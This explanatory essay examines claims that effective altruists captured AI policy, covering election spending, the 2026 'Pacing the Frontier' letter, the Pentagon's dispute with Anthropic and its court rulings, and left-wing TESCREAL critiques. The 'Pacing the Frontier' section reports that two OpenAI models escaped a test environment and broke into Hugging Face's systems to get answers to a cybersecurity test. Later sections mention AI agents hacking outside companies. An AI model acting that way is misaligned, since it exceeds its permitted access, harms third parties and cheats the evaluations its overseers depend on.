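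By June, AI safety advocates, whom critics accuse of buying influence, had spent more on elections than the industry's main network, so they had substantial money of their own. But the industry's network had raised far more than it had spent, and companies also spend money on lobbying. Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, almost as much as the whole safety side had spent on the elections by June.

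Much of the safety side's known money also came from a company, Anthropic. It has staff and investors with roots in effective altruism, but it sells AI, and its rivals can fairly ask what it hopes to gain from giving $20 million to Public First Action. That donation is public, but the group is a type of nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, and Transformer could say only that Anthropic was "at least partly" funding it. The group's funding is a better place to look for concealment than the biographies of individual advocates.

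Neither side's spending had achieved much. Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, told Fortune it was too early to call either strategy a success or a failure.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the police before OpenAI connected it with its own tests.

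Two bills followed on 23 July. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in as his reason. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act.

On 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that no company or country could risk slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow down together. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing that work, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

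The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces a count made that evening: 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10 per cent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 per cent) and 199 from Google (about 2 per cent). Anthropic's employees were the most likely to sign, but about half of the signatures came from its competitors.

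Dean Ball, who had attacked SB 1047 two years earlier as the work of effective altruists, also signed the letter. He was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He wrote that he did not know whether AI development would ever need to slow, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for it. Ball had not necessarily changed his mind about SB 1047, since the letter asked for research and diplomacy rather than legal liability, but it would be hard to describe him as part of an effective altruist network.

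### The Stanford Review's investigation

Three months later the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. He says they exploited the break-in at Hugging Face, the open letter, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Goertzel had already made a similar charge about the resignation.

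Wang describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI development, but the letter asked for the tools to do so, not for their use. The difference matters because many people signed only on the understanding that they were not asking for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don’t want a pause".

Wang begins with the two bills, noting that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign and first among contributors to Obernolte's. American law forbids companies to give directly to congressional candidates, so rankings like these add up donations from a company's employees and its political committee. Wang gives no amounts and does not compare the bills with what Anthropic wanted. The donations are a reason to look into how the bills came about, but they can't connect the bills to the letter,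 which came out five days later.

The speed of the response is more suggestive. Lieu had a bill ready two days after the disclosure, and the letter's organisers had more than a thousand signatures within a week. Some of this work had probably started earlier. Obernolte's bill was a new version of an existing one, and Anthropic had published research in June arguing that the world needed tools for pacing AI. But people who want a law often draft it in advance and wait for an event that makes others pay attention. Gun-control groups, for example, bring bills forward after shootings. To show that the crisis was manufactured, Wang would need evidence that the people behind the bills and the letter helped cause it, and it was OpenAI's models that broke into Hugging Face.

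Wang then discusses the letter's organisers. The letter's website credited two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, with "organizational support". Page Hedley and Steven Adler lead Guidelight.

**Page Hedley** has had an account on the effective altruism movement's forum since 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences in 2016. From 2024 to 2025 he was a director at Longview Philanthropy, the second-largest funder of AI safety. He also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. This is good evidence that he belongs to the movement or is at least close to it.

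Wang also reports that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. The fund had closed more than a year before Hedley joined Longview and nearly four years before the letter, so the grant is not evidence of who organised the letter or why. Mentioning it mainly brings Sam Bankman-Fried's name into a story about events that happened while he was in prison. A grant from Longview to Guidelight with conditions about the letter would have been evidence of coordination.

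Wang's evidence about Steven Adler is weaker. Adler used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute, and Wang calls its founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist". But the institute exists to promote technological progress, so having worked there is poor evidence that Adler wants to slow technology down.

The other link is a donation Adler made in April 2026, three months before the break-in, to Jobs and Democracy PAC. This political committee gets most of its funds from Public First, which gets most of its money from Anthropic. Wang concludes that Adler's contributions "coincide" with Anthropic's. Both did give to the same cause, but Adler's donation shows only that he wanted the same candidates to win. There would be reason to suspect that he was acting on Anthropic's behalf if the company had been paying him.

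Wang singles out two of Encode's funders, one of them the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money and has many ties to effective altruism. Encode's donations page lists this fund among seven institutional supporters. The others are the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation of the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and three organisations that work with young people. The page gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell what share of the money comes from donors who worry about extinction.

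Encode also has a policy of refusing money from companies and from executives of the leading AI developers, though it accepts donations from their ordinary employees. If it follows this policy, Anthropic does not fund it. Wang found the list of funders on Encode's own website, which counts against the idea that anyone was hiding them.

Links of this kind are easy to find for almost anyone in technology or politics. For example, Joe Lonsdale, who helped pay for the campaign against Bores, once edited the Stanford Review. That doesn't show that Leading the Future commissioned Wang's article, and the case against Adler is no stronger.

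Two nonprofits openly organised the letter, which a thousand employees of rival companies signed on the same day. At least one of the nonprofits' leaders has long been close to effective altruism. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had also helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A year earlier, his company had been demanding Encode's correspondence about SB 53. Altman said that pacing AI as it became more capable was "in everyone’s interest", and that he had discussed the need for it with White House officials.

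## How did the charge become a message of the Trump administration?

When AI workers published their open letter in July 2026, people around President Trump had already spent nine months accusing Anthropic of manipulating AI policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI, said in October 2025 that the company was using fear to get the regulation it wanted. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, brought effective altruism into a contract dispute with Anthropic. By September the Pentagon was using the movement's name in a slogan.

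### Sacks's accusation

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). Sacks responded on X on 14 October that Anthropic's strategy was "based on fear-mongering" and that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the post the same day.

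The accusation was that Anthropic, an established firm, wanted to burden rival start-ups. This is capture as economists understand it, and the accusation did not depend on anyone's philosophy.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Anthropic would have preferred a single national standard. It had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because the ban offered no federal alternative, and the Senate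 had voted the ban down 99 to 1.

The exemption answers the claim about start-ups well. Anthropic was then earning revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year, so the law applied to Anthropic but not to small companies. But Sacks had complained about a frenzy across the states, and one law in California doesn't show what Anthropic wanted elsewhere.

In 2023 Reid Hoffman had privately suspected that "effective-altruism craziness" was behind Sam Altman's firing. He now defended Anthropic, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). In December Amodei went to Washington to meet Trump officials and senators from both parties. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described the visit as an attempt to mend relations with the White House.

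### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks also made a broader accusation against a network of organisations he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He alleged that effective altruist billionaires fund groups whose warnings make Americans distrust AI. The phrase adapts "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's name for the alliance of armed forces and arms makers that he feared would distort policy. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) sets out the argument and the replies to it.

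Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps organisations concerned with AI risk. She had found hundreds of them and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She put their combined spending at more than $1 billion. Sacks cited a poll as evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked. It found that 83 per cent of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, compared with only 39 per cent of Americans.

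A few donors did provide much of the money, but Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts to study and reduce the danger, so it is not the budget of a publicity campaign. Bankman-Fried's giving had ended three years earlier. The poll is the weakest evidence because China and the United States differ in many ways besides what these donors spent. Sacks would have needed to show that American opinion changed as the money arrived.

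Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaire donors talk about extinction. If the donors had created the public's distrust of AI, the public's fears should be more like theirs.

By June 2026 Sacks had stepped back from day-to-day AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), though he still advised Trump. By then some Trump supporters suspected that effective altruists were influencing their own side. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, had signed a letter from a group called Humans First, asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had played a part in the group's origins,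 and that some Trump allies suspected "astroturf", a campaign that hides big donors behind apparent grassroots support.

Supporters of Humans First deserved to know if rich donors were behind it, but such backing would not explain why Bannon signed. He is an unlikely recruit to effective altruism, since 70 per cent of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey cited by Nolan and Forlini.

### The Pentagon contract

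The dispute with the Pentagon was about two restrictions in Anthropic's terms, which prohibited the use of its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed, largely from undisputed facts.

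On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 26 February Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" accept.

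The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" but did not mention effective altruism. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic and Amodei, "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", had tried to "strong-arm the United States military into submission". He also mocked the company's "defective altruism" and forbade any military contractor to do business with Anthropic. Nolan and Forlini quote Hegseth beside the slogans of September 2026 without giving a date, but he wrote this on 27 February, almost seven months earlier.

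Hegseth said Anthropic's "true objective" was "to seize veto power" over military operations. There is some evidence for this claim of control. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander would have good reason to reject a product on those terms.

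But the restrictions applied only to Anthropic's own product. The company could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. People can also object to mass surveillance without being effective altruists.

Anthropic's refusal is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory, because the company feared that the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Michael thought that Anthropic was exploiting the negotiations for publicity, but the company would have been risking that revenue to get it.

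### Two laws and two courts

Effective altruism was not a legal ground for either of Hegseth's two designations. He made them under different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Anthropic (2026) explains the difference in its brief to the appeals court.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Federal district court (Judge Rita Lin) | Federal appeals court (Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson) |
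| **Law behind the designation** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Date of ruling** | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| **Constitutional claims** | The government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process | Rejected |

The law in the San Francisco case lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if there is a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also said the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on restrictive terms, wanted a say in approving operations, became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and questioned how the military had used Claude in one operation.

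Lin found the fear of sabotage baseless. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and Anthropic had no access to the copies the military was using. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it. Lin held that the law targets covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. She also noted that on 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as hostile, Michael had emailed Amodei a draft contract with the words "I think we are very close here". The government did not try to defend Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

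Hegseth's remarks about effective altruism helped Anthropic in court. Lin cited them, along with the phrases "Silicon Valley ideology" and "corporate virtue-signaling", as evidence that he was punishing the company for its opinions. The First Amendment protects those opinions whether or not they come from effective altruism, so Lin did not have to decide what Anthropic's leaders believed.

A month later the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat continued use of Claude as a risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Krumins and Ligon (2026), summarising the ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, report that he found Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority"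 and that weighing the dangers of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the courts also disagreed about the Constitution after looking at much the same events. A central question is whether the government punished Anthropic for refusing the contract or for talking about it. When the three appeals judges declined to suspend the designation in April, they called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin emphasised that the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years and called Anthropic a risk only after the dispute became public. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which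 was still open in mid-November.

Hegseth can fairly say that a court upheld his decision, but neither court found that effective altruists had captured Anthropic or that Anthropic had captured anyone else.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for a slower pace, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies.

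Trump rejected the idea within days. On social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". They spoke at a conference run by *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks hosts with three other investors. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as an "unlikely marriage of convenience" that has lasted.

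At about the same time, the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, adding that the country would "continue to be AI DOMINANT!" The post came from the account of the department's chief technology officer, Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic and then written the case for excluding it. He was now campaigning against the philosophy that Hegseth had blamed. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, which he also called "dangerous".

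*Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor on 17 September, described the posts as an administration campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. The Pentagon's post was therefore part of a wider effort.

The officials accused the people they were attacking of different faults. Trump's word "hoax" and Sacks's "fear-mongering" imply that those people don't believe their own warnings, while Michael's "deep-rooted ideology" implies that the belief is sincere.

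Scribner reports that the administration also made a policy argument, that slowing down could let China overtake the United States. This is a serious objection, and its strength depends on whether China would slow down too, which has nothing to do with effective altruism. Nolan and Forlini conclude that opponents of regulation were using the culture war to discredit worries about AI before those worries could become law. The slogan appeared within days of the companies' calls for a slowdown, which supports their conclusion.

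### The White House memo

In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. A political adviser to Trump wrote the memo with him in mind, but the adviser did not work for the White House, so the memo was not a statement of government policy.

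The memo says effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but does not directly connect any of them to Amodei.

Effective altruists do discuss whether shrimp can suffer, and longtermists do care about people who don't exist yet. But the memo misrepresents concern for these groups as a preference for them. William MacAskill's definition of effective altruism counts everyone's wellbeing equally, so a foreigner matters as much as a citizen, not more. Someone who thinks a government should put its own citizens first may still object to that. The memo would have been fairer if it had presented this as a disagreement about values.

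The memo's claims about the Amodei family are also partly true. It names Dario Amodei among the people who "built" the movement's network, together with his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led Open Philanthropy. It calls these ties "The Anthropic knot". Dario Amodei was close to the movement early on, but other people founded its best-known organisations. The family ties are real, though they do not show that the movement runs Anthropic or the reverse.

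Curi and Caputo also report a more personal objection. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". Amodei had met Trump in 2025, at an energy summit in Pennsylvania, and said they had a good conversation.

### Bankman-Fried returns

The memo also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been in custody for three years, without explaining how he relates to the rest of it. The conservative site HotAir made the connection explicit in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026), published on 18 September. Strom accepts that some fear of AI is "certainly organic", but argues that Amodei and nearly everyone else in AI safety belong to the circle that produced FTX, and that their organisations are "for all intents and purposes, a clan".

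The financial claim in Strom's headline was accurate in 2022, but Bankman-Fried's Anthropic shares had no voting rights, and the FTX estate has since sold them. Little evidence supports calling the connection "spiritual". Amodei was already worried about advanced AI years before Bankman-Fried founded FTX.

Strom also reproduces a post by a group called the Innovation Council, which quotes someone saying that Amodei is "copying literally the exact same tactics" as Bankman-Fried to get a "regulatory monopoly". Both men did ask Washington to regulate their own industries, and rivals accused both of wanting rules that suited them. But many executives have done the same, including Altman. The comparison makes an ordinary lobbying dispute sound criminal, because Bankman-Fried went to prison for taking his customers' money. It includes no evidence that Amodei has done anything like that.

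Some attacks on "AI doomers" may have been part of a hidden campaign. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) found that more than 80 influencers had probably received money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on doomers, and that most of the posts did not disclose this. It connects some of the campaigns to Innovation Council Action, which does not reveal its donors, and links that group to one of Trump's AI advisers. Model Republic is not neutral, because it belongs to the Midas Project, which criticises the AI companies and which OpenAI had subpoenaed. Its findings give no reason to think that anyone paid Strom, and a paid post can still be accurate. But undisclosed payments for a shared message would be better evidence of concealment and coordination than friendships are.

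### The comparison with online censorship

The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against censorship, gave conservatives another reason to distrust AI safety advocates. Its article *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares these advocates with the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation. It describes a cycle in which AI companies commission safety tests, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives the testers more power.

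The article's main example is Aviv Ovadya, a former fellow of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank whose "Hamilton 68" project tracked supposed Russian influence online. In 2021 Ovadya suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's posts without banning him, such as delaying them for seven days or making readers pass a comprehension test first. In 2023 OpenAI appointed him to a committee advising on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. The article also criticises METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and works with Anthropic, because its chief executive has argued for open borders and because it collaborates with RAND, which gets over half its money from the federal government.

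The article has a point about power, because whoever decides which AI models are safe enough to release will influence what millions of people can use. The testers should be independent of the companies they test. The comparison with censorship is also reasonable for some rules. One question for OpenAI's grants was how AI assistants should talk about public figures, and setting rules for that is close to deciding what people may read.

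The charge is much weaker against tests for the dangers that most worry AI safety advocates, because testing whether a model can break into a company's computers does not restrict anyone's opinions. Ovadya is one person who moved from social media to AI, where he advised a scheme for consulting the public. The chief executive's views on immigration don't affect whether METR's tests are accurate. RAND's federal money comes from a government that Trump now leads. The article would need an example of a safety test used to suppress a political view. Less than a month earlier, a federal judge had found that the Trump administration itself had punished Anthropic for its speech.

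### What the accused said

Anthropic's leaders say they are not effective altruists, and Curi and Caputo collect their statements. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles that guide Claude, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member of the movement.

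These denials are incomplete, given the company's history. Besides the ties TIME found among its early staff and funders, Dario Amodei once advised Open Philanthropy, whose former head now works at Anthropic. These ties may grow. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers*, a critical account, predicts that many people who became rich through AI will give through effective altruist grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving.

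None of this proves the denials are false, since people can take ideas and money from a movement without joining it. Daniela Amodei rejected a label, which leaves open how far she shares the movement's ideas. Askell's statement is harder to reconcile with what TIME found, at least for the company's early years. A fuller answer would include what Anthropic's founders took from effective altruism and where they disagree with it.

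Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay helped to inspire the movement, defends it in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026). He writes that donors guided by evaluators such as GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, while the Trump administration has cut foreign aid. He says he is "not an AI doomer" and that recent hacks by AI agents have shown the movement's warnings to be right.

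Singer's figures are a good answer to the memo's picture of a cult that cares more about shrimp than families. They don't show whether the movement has too much influence over AI, because an organisation can save lives in one field and be overbearing in another. Singer partly agrees with the administration on that question, writing that effective altruists "have inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for a slower pace. He regards this as an achievement and describes it as persuasion.

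Effective altruists probably did not inspire Altman and Musk to want a slowdown. One of Altman's advisers still insists that rogue effective altruists organised his firing, and Musk had spent two years suing Altman. The hacks are a simpler explanation, because they gave every leading company a reason to worry. A less flattering possibility is that the leading companies would benefit from a slowdown that stopped others from catching up. That would be the kind of capture Sacks described in October 2025, but it would not require anyone involved to be an effective altruist.

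## Do critics on the left and the right make the same accusation?

Critics on the left and the right attack the same movement and often use the same evidence, but they disagree about who has captured whom. Trump's allies and accelerationists say that effective altruists obstruct the AI industry. Many left-wing and academic critics say that effective altruists helped to build the industry and still serve it. Some critics make the opposite claim, that billionaires or AI companies have captured the movement.

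### Effective altruists as obstacles

The Trump administration made the charge of obstruction well known in September 2026, but others had made it earlier. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (The Nation), finds earlier versions in David Sacks's posts and in Breitbart. Sacks wrote that the AI safety campaign aimed for "Global AI Governance", which he called a power grab by bureaucrats and "globalist institutions". The Breitbart columnist John Nolte argued in May 2026 that effective altruists were using scare tactics to give globalists control of AI.

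Futrelle calls this a conspiracy theory and suggests a simpler reason for Trump's sudden interest: chip stocks had plunged after Dario Amodei talked about slowing AI down. But Futrelle also criticizes the movement, whose excesses the article's subheading calls "far worse" than doomerism.

Sacks's accusations do not fit together well. He also says Anthropic wants rules that would handicap its competitors, but a company trying to dominate a market has little reason to hand control of it to international officials.

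### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres set out the most ambitious left-wing theory in a paper published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all, and trace the goal to seven overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper, and Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* goes through its history in more detail. The seven are:

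- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example by living much longer or becoming much cleverer.
- Extropianism: an early, libertarian kind of transhumanism that expected intelligence and order to grow without limit.
- Singularitarianism: machines will soon surpass human intelligence and then improve themselves too fast for people to follow.
- Cosmism: humanity's descendants, including AIs and minds uploaded to computers, should spread through the universe and re-engineer it.
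- Rationalism: a community around the website LessWrong whose members try to reason better and often worry about AI. It has little to do with the older philosophical tradition of the same name.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism.

Gebru and Torres argue that all seven ideologies descend from eugenics. Francis Galton coined that word in 1883 for improving the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, who soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society, gave the name "transhumanism" to the hope that humanity could transcend itself. Genetic engineering later made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres regard the transhumanists who welcomed this prospect as a second wave of eugenicists.

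Transhumanism is connected to the other ideologies through a few people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took part in the extropian movement and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He later estimated that the universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, which longtermists could use to argue for preventing extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another extropian, founded an institute in 2000 to work on superhuman AI and started LessWrong in 2009. Demis Hassabis secured money for DeepMind from the investor Peter Thiel after a 2010 conference on the coming "Singularity".

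Gebru and Torres also find a shared belief in paradise and apocalypse. Bostrom, for example, warned that "doom" was the default outcome of a misaligned AGI but still wanted someone to build an aligned one. On this view, fear of AI is a reason for the right people to build it first. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, adopts the argument and says the threat of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first". Anthropic fits this part of the thesis well, because its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and then started a rival company.

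The paper's practical objection is that nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything, whereas an engineer testing a bridge knows what the bridge is for. Gebru and Torres say that companies use talk of future extinction to call themselves safety organisations while "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". In this account, effective altruists give the industry a purpose and an excuse for this conduct.

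### How well does the bundle hold together?

Gebru and Torres's evidence about money is strongest for the companies' early years. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, most of it from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. People who worried about AI clearly helped to start the industry. Torres made a stronger claim in 2023, writing in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the ideologies were "a central reason" why OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying to create AGI. This is harder to establish, because Microsoft and Google can expect to make money from AI whatever they think of the far future.

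Some of the connections rest on association. Globaia's funding chart lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under Elon Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advised xAI.

The most detailed published objection is Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the label describes assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange, but argues that people can share assumptions without belonging to one movement. Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cause deaths, to Democrats and Republicans. Both parties believe in elections, which a medieval peasant would need explained, but the explanation would not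 show the peasant how the parties differ.

Brennan also says that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held all of them, but an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres's evidence of danger includes fundraising, talking to governments and advising people on how to deal with journalists, which all social movements do.

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the theory a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. The philosopher Seth Lazar says it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Oliver Habryka, who works on LessWrong, joked that he had never in his life "met a cosmist".

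At least one prominent cosmist, Ben Goertzel, is a problem for the thesis. He wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010 and helped to popularise the term AGI. In September 2026 he accused effective altruists of manipulating the media to spread fear of the technology he wants to build.

Torres's answer to examples like this is that the conflict between doomers and accelerationists is a family quarrel, according to RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true of the distant future, but Jaiswal's list of influential figures in the bundle includes both Moskovitz, whose money supports AI safety groups, and Andreessen, whose firm funds the campaign against AI rules. A theory that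 groups them together can't explain which side wins a fight over a bill.

The eugenics claim needs the most care, because where an idea came from does not determine what its later supporters believe. Peter Singer's argument about a drowning child, the usual starting point for effective altruism, has no obvious connection with Huxley. But some of the evidence does not depend on where the ideas came from. Globaia cites messages from 1996 in which leading extropians ranked races by intelligence, and quotes Carla Zoe Cremer's description of an effective altruist scoring system that took points away from anyone with an IQ of 100. These are reasons to criticise the people responsible, but they do not explain why anyone builds AI.

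*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes the seven groups as "distinct but overlapping communities". The overlap is large for Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but it may be close to zero for a typical donor to malaria charities.

### Did billionaires capture the movement?

Many left-wing critics leave out eugenics and begin with the donors. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, says that billionaires' economic interests seem to have captured the movement intellectually. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (The New Republic, October 2026), Gyauch-Lewis argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they already wanted to build.

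This conflicts with the TESCREAL thesis more than it first appears to. If billionaires picked a philosophy to excuse what they were going to do anyway, the philosophy did not cause them to do it, but Gebru and Torres's argument depends on the ideologies driving that behavior. The claim about Silicon Valley's elite is also too broad, since Andreessen, Sacks and Joe Lonsdale are rich investors who oppose the AI safety movement or fund its opponents.

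Jacob Davis, writing in Jacobin in November 2026, uses better evidence. Davis reports that Coefficient Giving granted about $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million, or 58 per cent, went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety. Global health and development got about $150 million, or 18 per cent. Davis concludes that the movement now mainly maintains a small subculture around the tech industry, with a growing number of fellowships, think tanks and conferences for its own members.

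Davis argues that AI safety fails the movement's own test for choosing causes. On this view, extra money can achieve little because nobody has a robust technical plan for making AI safe, and the cause seems far from neglected when Anthropic has just gone public at a value of around $1.5 trillion. But investors paid for a share of Anthropic's future profits, and very little of the money is for safety research.

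Davis's next argument, which partly answers this objection, is that much safety research also makes AI more useful, so money spent on safety can speed up the industry. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. If Davis is right, an effective altruist who funds research to prevent a disaster could also help an AI company sell more chatbots.

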